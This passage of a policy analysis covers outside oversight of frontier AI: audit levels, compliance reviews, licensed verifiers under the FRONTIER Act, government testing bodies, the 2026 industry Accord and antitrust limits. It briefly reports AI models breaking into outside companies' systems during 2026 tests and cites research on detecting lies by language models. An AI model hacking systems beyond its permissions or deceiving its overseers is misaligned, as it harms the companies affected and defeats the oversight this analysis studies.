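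The new body might itself come under the control of the industry it oversees. Brundage and colleagues would reserve a significant share of board seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, let several governments appoint and remove members, and pay staff more than government salaries so that the body could compete for experts. Most of this needs legislation. Until it passes, Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors and insurers to pressure companies and auditors, which is a much weaker check.

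### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) makes a more modest proposal, in which an outside reviewer would check whether a company keeps the commitments in its safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass this compliance review every year, because judging whether the framework is strict enough to keep people safe would take a separate adequacy review.

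Compliance reviews could still do some good. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Some will withhold information for fear of retaliation, so the review needs confidential interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Reviews could also give rivals reliable evidence that their competitors are keeping their promises. Such evidence might make OpenAI less likely to use the clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response to those of its competitors.

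Almost any conduct can satisfy a vague promise. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise into specific checks, called controls. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. The reviewer could ask whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether staff reconsider the threats every quarter and whether they meet to discuss it after each release. The reviewer would then test a random sample of such controls. This makes a broken promise easier to spot, although a company could end up completing the checklist without thinking about the risk.

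The large accounting firms have experience with compliance reviews and sensitive information but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. In their minimalist version of a review, an accounting firm reads high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place. In their comprehensive version, accountants and specialists also interview staff and examine technical systems every 12 months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

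The minimalist version does not require the company to delay anything, whatever the reviewer finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues more broadly that outside testers cannot change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Neither kind of review makes anyone safer unless a bad finding leads to a repair, a delay or a penalty.

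### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a great deal of uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. A Level 3 or 4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that raise billions from investors. The time audits take from senior staff may be a greater burden, since managers have to negotiate the terms, lawyers supervise what the company discloses, and engineers answer questions.

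The burden would be heavier for small developers, because some costs are the same whatever a company's size. A paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. That risk is a good argument for limiting the most demanding audits to the most capable models, but it does little to justify exempting the largest developers.

Delay is harder to deal with. Companies release major models so often that a Level 2 audit begun when a model was finished might end after its successor had gone on sale. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, and use software to monitor models continuously for changes. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a further review. Because the auditors would already know the company, they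 could concentrate on what was new. Their conclusions would lapse if the model or its safeguards changed materially, although there is no agreement yet on how large a change would count.

Audits are also meant to cause some delay. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test it again before deciding whether to release it. An auditor who finds a serious fault will and should lengthen that cycle. A company that gives auditors only a few days avoids the delay but puts them under the same deadline pressure that made its own judgement suspect. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnarounds from outside evaluators.

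Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend recording which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a monitored room. Companies already take similar precautions with prospective buyers, who may need to see trade secrets before a merger. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own employees but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

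Audits differ in what confidential information they need. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well an auditor performed three tasks with different amounts of access, data and computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors. Some saw only a model's answers, while others also saw the internal calculations behind them.

One auditing task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups of people differently. More questions and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals, so a company could protect its secrets by offering the auditor more questions and computing power instead of internal access. Another task was to detect lies by large language models. Access to one layer of the model's internal calculations helped considerably, but deeper access added little.

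In the remaining task, the auditor had to determine whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or substituted the model's answer to a different question. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive, and extra data or computing power could not replace it. The experiment used small, purpose-built models, so the exact trade-offs may differ for frontier AI. But it suggests that a company can reasonably keep its model's inner workings private when the auditor trusts the company's answers, and that the auditor most needs access when the company's honesty is in doubt.

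## The case for government-licensed verifiers and government testing

The auditors described so far mostly depend on a company's invitation. They get the access their contract allows, and the company decides what to do about their findings. Some people therefore want examiners to have a legal right to see the evidence, and government to have the power to act on it. Government could license private verifiers and require developers to use them, or it could test the models itself.

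The accidents of July 2026 strengthened this argument. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that nobody detected the break-ins at the time, and that no independent institution would have found them if Anthropic had kept quiet. They say the same of OpenAI's accident, but this is less convincing because Hugging Face disclosed that break-in before OpenAI did. Neither writer is neutral. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped invent the idea.

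### Regulatory markets

Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate. An early version appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023, updated 2026) argues that legislators and officials cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough to keep up with AI. Industry bodies have the technical knowledge, but in their view, deciding how much risk to accept in return for a benefit is a political choice, and voters cannot remove the engineers who make it. Hadfield and Clark would have government decide what regulation must achieve and let private firms work out how to achieve it.

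The government first sets an outcome, which could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The law requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but the company can choose which one and can switch later. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and, if the government authorises it, collects fines. The government keeps measuring results, and if a regulator's clients fall short, the government can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to the regulator's licence.

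The regulators compete on price and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because all must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope this market will attract investors and engineers who would never join a government agency, and that these people will build better tools for overseeing AI. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, each with its own goals, so governments would not have to agree on one set of technical rules.

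Hadfield and Clark work through the example of stopping people from using AI models to make biological weapons. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts decides which companies qualify. At first the test is general: a company's work must justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not get significant help from a model, even using the best attack methods known. The panel decides what counts as high confidence and makes the test more specific as it learns more.

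Hadfield and Clark concede that this kind of market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing some of them. Frontier AI is close to having that few developers.

### Fathom's opt-in model

Fathom, which says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, adapted the idea to American politics. In *Fathom on Private AI Governance*, Freedman considered federal legislation unrealistic and looked to the states instead. According to the California State Senate's *In The News*, state senator Jerry McNerney proposed voluntary review panels for AI programs, and Freedman hoped other states would copy them.

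Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Government sets the outcomes and licenses the verifiers, as in regulatory markets, but developers choose whether to take part. Those that do can earn a certificate that customers trust and what Fathom calls "legal clarity", which Scholl describes as partial protection from certain kinds of liability. If a certified system caused harm, the people it injured would find it harder to win some kinds of lawsuit against the developer.

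An opt-in scheme is easier to pass into law than a compulsory one, and legal protection gives companies a reason to join. But a company that expects to fail can stay out. The protection also makes a certificate valuable to a developer even if the assessment was superficial. The public would then face a danger that the assessment had missed, and victims would have less chance of compensation. Scholl adds that Fathom left out the penalties that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose. A Fathom verifier that finds a serious problem can refuse the certificate, but it may then lose the client.

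### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, with stricter requirements for larger companies. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. These two requirements correspond to the compliance and adequacy reviews that Homewood and colleagues distinguish.

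The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. Once hired, an IVO would have a right of access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, subject to reasonable security rules. Its work would cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases, so a research prototype like the one in OpenAI's July accident would not be exempt.

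The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

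The bill is weaker when a problem is serious but not yet an emergency. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not responding to its report. Failing to carry out the recommended repairs is not a listed offence, although the bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

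The standard also leaves a lot to the verifier. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must reduce this risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would reject that gamble, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company's customers and the damage fell on everyone else. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this kind of choice, but the bill would leave much of it to the Commerce Department and the IVOs it licenses.

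Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's flexibility. Licensing verifiers keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so methods can change as models do. The coverage thresholds are less flexible, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise them by regulation but not lower them. If companies learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

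Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft, which they released in June and then split up. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two more Republicans and another Democrat as sponsors, and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the whole package might reach a floor vote in December.

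The two sponsors have since disagreed over changes to the bill. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

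### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

Scholl's objection applies to every version in which developers choose their verifier. A licence sets a minimum standard, and a verifier that does more than the minimum takes longer and charges more, so it loses clients to one that does not. Government approval does not remove this pressure. Credit rating agencies faced the same pressure, and the penalties against them came too late and were too small to change their behaviour. Scholl also doubts that customers will insist on strict verification. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they suffer if it burns down, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it.

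Freedman and Hadfield do not address this objection in their August article. They argue that independent verification will become a profession, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers who need reliable assessments. Insurers might well prefer a strict verifier, but the market for insuring frontier AI is still small, and Freedman and Hadfield say insurers are waiting for trusted assessments before entering it.

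Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and they rely on government to measure results and revoke licences. They add that competitors have a reason to expose a regulator that cheats, and that officials can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. All of this requires a government willing to spend money on oversight and to punish a firm that fails.

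Measuring results works for self-driving cars, because there are enough accidents to compare one verifier's clients with another's, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a careful verifier's only client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's only client has a 3% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has an 86% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and have no reason to revoke either licence.

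Officials therefore need to catch poor work before it leads to disaster, and the most direct way is to redo some of the verifiers' assessments. Suppose that being lenient keeps a client worth $10 million a year to a verifier, and that losing its licence would cost the verifier $50 million. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of being caught that year is above 20%. If the government redid a quarter of all assessments and caught every lenient one, leniency would no longer be profitable. Fines would also help by raising the cost of being caught. In practice, a second examiner would miss some poor work, so the government would have to check more often or impose larger penalties.

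Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Scholl accepts that random assignment would remove the incentive to please clients, but argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. That is true of purely random assignment, but under the shared fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, verifiers would still compete for the approval of an independent administrator instead of a developer. The administrator would need enough expertise to tell a good plan from one that is merely well written, and enough independence to resist lobbying by developers and verifiers.

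The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. The Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The department could also order another assessment at any time to check earlier findings. But the developer would still choose its IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. With protection this broad, though, a careless verifier would face little penalty beyond losing its licence.

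### Governments that test models themselves

Redoing a verifier's work requires people with the skills to have done it themselves. Hadfield and Clark accept that even a government that relies on private regulators needs its own technical experts. Britain and the United States already have some such experts.

Britain set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". It tests whether models could help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, how well they can act on their own, and how easily people can get round their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on national security dangers such as hacking and weapons.

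Neither body can block a release. Hadfield and Clark note that neither country requires developers to use its government's tests. A company can therefore withhold a model from the testers, or hear their concerns and release it anyway. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, because the testers may find a flaw they missed and a bad relationship with government could hurt them later. But these reasons are weakest when a company expects an unwelcome result.

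CAISI's legal position has another weakness. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later Secretary could reorganise or abolish it without Congress's approval. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have written the centre into law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft also gave it $100 million a year.

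In the same week, President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful AI models, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described as a pivot towards oversight, at least on national security. The order provides for voluntary government review of models before release, which gives companies access to government expertise but gives officials no power over companies that decline.

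Government testers have two advantages that private verifiers would struggle to match. They can use classified knowledge, and they do not depend on developers for business, so the problem Scholl identifies hardly arises.

But governments want their country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and they use those companies' models themselves. Hadfield and Clark expect companies to exploit these interests by arguing that regulation would harm innovation and competitiveness. A government tester whose minister has promised to beat China in AI may also hesitate to recommend delaying a leading domestic model, even though no company pays for the testing.

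Changes of government can undo testing arrangements too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of certain powerful models to report the models' red-team test results to the Commerce Department. The order was withdrawn in January 2025, ending the requirement. Freedman hopes that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" about AI from politics, but Scholl calls this fanciful, pointing out that the evidence for vaccines has not kept them out of politics. Private verifiers would also depend on politicians for their licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee, could issue an emergency order after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security, even if the Under Secretary disagreed.

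Staffing is also a problem, because frontier developers want the same specialists and can usually pay them much more. Hadfield and Clark think that even a well-staffed agency would be poor at inventing new testing tools, because governments are not built to take the financial risks involved. This is a better argument for buying tools from private firms than for leaving the testing to them. Officials can use a purchased tool or repeat a private verifier's test without having invented it.

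Some members of Congress want government testing to be compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy Department programme that would test the most powerful models before they could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is used to handling secrets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, also wants mandatory government review and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

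Compulsory testing would solve the access problem but make staffing matter more, since every release would have to wait for the agency. The newsletter similarly complains that if only three firms qualify as licensed verifiers, the shortage can keep a company off the market even though no one has found its model unsafe.

Government testers could avoid becoming a bottleneck by repeating only a sample of the verifiers' work and concentrating on the dangers where classified knowledge matters most. The FRONTIER Act's section on verification would let officials read an IVO's full report and supporting materials and order another assessment, but it would not give them the right to test the model themselves.

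## The case for standards written jointly by the companies

Licensing verifiers requires a law, and Congress has not passed one. Frontier developers could instead agree on common standards now, pay outsiders to check compliance, and let legislation follow. Six companies began this process with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a permanent body to write standards for the most capable models.

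### Reasons not to wait for a law

Companies can move faster than Congress. They signed the Accord less than eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in. The FRONTIER Act was introduced a week after that disclosure and was still before a House committee when they signed. A standards body could also replace an outdated test without Congress having to amend a statute. Demis Hassabis proposed such a body in July 2026, when he was running Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested revising the tests about every three months.

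The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these models, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the new body's funding, so that the body can compete for such people and afford the computing power for large tests.

Common standards would also put the same burden on every rival. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $300 million if it waited alone, because customers would switch to competitors, but only $50 million if every competitor waited too. A company that valued the extra safety at $100 million would refuse to wait alone but would agree to a rule that bound them all. Each company would then gain by secretly skipping the extra month while the others kept their word, so the agreement needs outside checks.

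Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that AI now speeds up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace, and that a group of agents more capable than the one in July could do catastrophic damage. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic promised these evaluators continuing access whether or not its rivals did the same. Amodei also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

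Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill to do this and no wish to flatter a competitor, but they might exaggerate its faults, and they would learn its secrets. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that coordination was unnecessary because companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

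### The Accord

The Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. (The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.) Each company pledges to put four layers of control in place.

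| Layer | What the company undertakes | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them hacking into systems | Which tests to run, and what makes controls "robust" |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How separate the team must be from the people running the controls |
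| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | The auditor's qualifications, independence and methods, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Independent board committee | To receive reports from the internal and external examiners and ensure that the company fixes problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The commitments cover training as well as release, so they would apply to a research prototype like the one in the July break-in. But the external auditor would check whether controls work "as intended", which means measuring them against the company's own intentions. That is closer to what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review than to a review of whether the protections are adequate.

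Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review notes that it creates no legal duty or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The companies also choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still act against a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC could easily show that a company had hired no auditor, but it would struggle to show that the company's controls were not "robust".

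More specific promises came on 3 December, when the White House's AI task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

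The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they could start a month before the standards exist. The standards are also internal, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different ones. The December deadline may require little new from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already brought in outside evaluators by November. It could make more difference at companies that have allowed less scrutiny.

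The Accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and develop standards together, which is much harder than agreeing on principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended the 4 December launch of principles that King Charles III had convened them to discuss. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nearly everyone can agree with that, but a standard would have to specify details such as how long to test a model or which results should delay its release.

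### The planned standards authority

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing one before Amodei published his essay. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had apparently not announced a launch.

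Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's reporting, gives the most detailed account of the authority's tasks. The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting accidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also work out what companies' voluntary safety commitments require in practice. This could fill some gaps in the Accord, such as who counts as a competent auditor.

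The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members think that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has too few resources to test models thoroughly. An authority with its own testers would depend less on reports from companies and their auditors, but it would need access to unreleased models and might repeat CAISI's work.

The group has considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser. She has the expertise, but METR might need the authority's approval to work as an auditor. Paul Christiano, another possible adviser, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The field has so few specialists that the authority will have trouble finding knowledgeable people without such ties. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the group had not yet approached everyone on its lists.

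### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

The companies modelled their proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

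The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, oversees FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, and brokers punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC. Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA. An expelled brokerage loses most of its business, so members have to take FINRA seriously. Even so, critics accuse FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

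The planned AI authority would have no government regulator above it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Unless a law or contract prevented this, a company could ignore an unfavorable finding, leave the authority and keep selling its models.

Hassabis had proposed a federally overseen body much closer to FINRA. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that companies had not seen, so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown. In July he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios'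 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The White House drafted an executive order to create such a body, but 李 reports that the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before government got involved. A future administration may find it difficult to add oversight. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Congress would probably have to act before another agency could do the same for AI.

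### Would the companies set the bar too low?

Companies that write their own standards may choose ones they already meet. There is some reason to suspect this of the Accord, since Zuckerberg and Huang both signed it after opposing the executive order. If they and Amodei could all accept the text, it probably requires little of any of them.

Even a modest standard might bring the least careful companies closer to the others, and it would give auditors something definite to check. The companies could raise the standard as testing improved, but if every member has to agree, the least willing company decides how strict it becomes.

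A better answer is to stop the companies from controlling the standard. FINRA tries to do this by having more public than industry representatives on its board, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members' own interests can shift over time. They propose that AI companies fund shared testing tools but not the writing of standards, and that public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. Each company would also sign a multi-year agreement tying its funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not keep funding the body while quietly denying testers access.

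These rules would make weak standards much less likely. They would also require the three founders to pay for a body that could embarrass them, and reports of their plan do not mention any such limits on their influence.

### Smaller companies and newcomers

A standard can also be too demanding, if the companies that write it want to keep competitors out. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to who writes them. Smaller developers had already objected in August that Washington was keeping an AI rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

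Hassabis partly answers this objection. His scheme would apply only to models that scored above a threshold on a set of tests, which would exempt most start-ups and university researchers. The board would include independent experts and open-source developers, whose models anyone can download. Audits should also be affordable for any company that can pay to train a frontier model.

But the threshold does not protect the company that the leaders have most reason to fear, one that is about to catch up with them. The authority would decide when that company's models counted as "frontier" and which auditors could examine them, and a shortage of approved auditors could delay their release. A right to appeal to someone outside the industry would help, as would a public timetable that applied equally to founders and newcomers.

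A scheme that does not bind newcomers has the opposite problem. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to follow the Accord. Courts might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care and hold the newcomer to it, but that could take years. Until then, the signatories would bear costs that their new rival avoided, which undermines the argument about equal burdens.

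### Would voluntary standards replace a law?

Another worry is that the companies' promises will convince lawmakers that the problem is being handled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the White House's message to the companies as "police yourselves". A voluntary scheme could also make a law harder to pass, because companies that oppose regulation could cite the scheme when arguing against one.

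The leading advocates of joint standards say they want laws too. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Hassabis's plan, because Amodei wanted a government agency that could, from the beginning, block a release.

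Voluntary standards could make legislation easier, since Congress could adopt tests that companies had already tried and drop those that failed. This depends partly on setting a date for the standards to become mandatory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who runs the safety research organisation LawZero, said of Hassabis's plan that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary rules to mandatory ones. Neither the Accord nor the December deadlines provides one. Without one, a company can sincerely support regulation in principle while its lobbyists oppose each bill that comes up.

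### The antitrust problem

Some of the most useful agreements between AI companies might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The legal risk therefore depends on what the companies agree to do.

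| Agreement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods or accident reports | Low, if companies leave out prices and launch dates | Each company still makes its own commercial decisions |
| Adopting common safety standards | Moderate | Buyers can compare products more easily, but a standard could exclude a rival |
| Refusing to deal with companies that fail the standard | High | A court might consider it a boycott |
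| Delaying releases or limiting the pace of progress | Highest | It resembles an agreement to limit output |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from joint safety testing that would clearly benefit the public. According to an article in Lawfare, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

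Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would have much the same defence.

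Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His concern is similar to Cohere's. A waiver limited to test methods and accident reports would give the companies little opportunity to exclude rivals, but one that covered release dates would give them much more.

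Other options stop short of a waiver. Another Lawfare article suggests that the FTC and the Justice Department publish guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could also create legal safe harbours for particular kinds of cooperation. Guidance would be quicker, but it would not bind the courts or prevent private lawsuits.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed such a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because executives can share an opinion without making one. They may cite the private talks about a standards body, but talks about how to test models do not necessarily cover delaying them.

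Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force and attended the December meeting, so the FTC seems unlikely to challenge the deadlines agreed there. But an official's approval does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. The SEC's supervision gives the securities industry firmer protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to oversee them. The planned AI authority would have no such regulator above it, so its members could be sued over rules that a government-supervised body might safely enforce.

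## The doubt that current tests can show a system is safe

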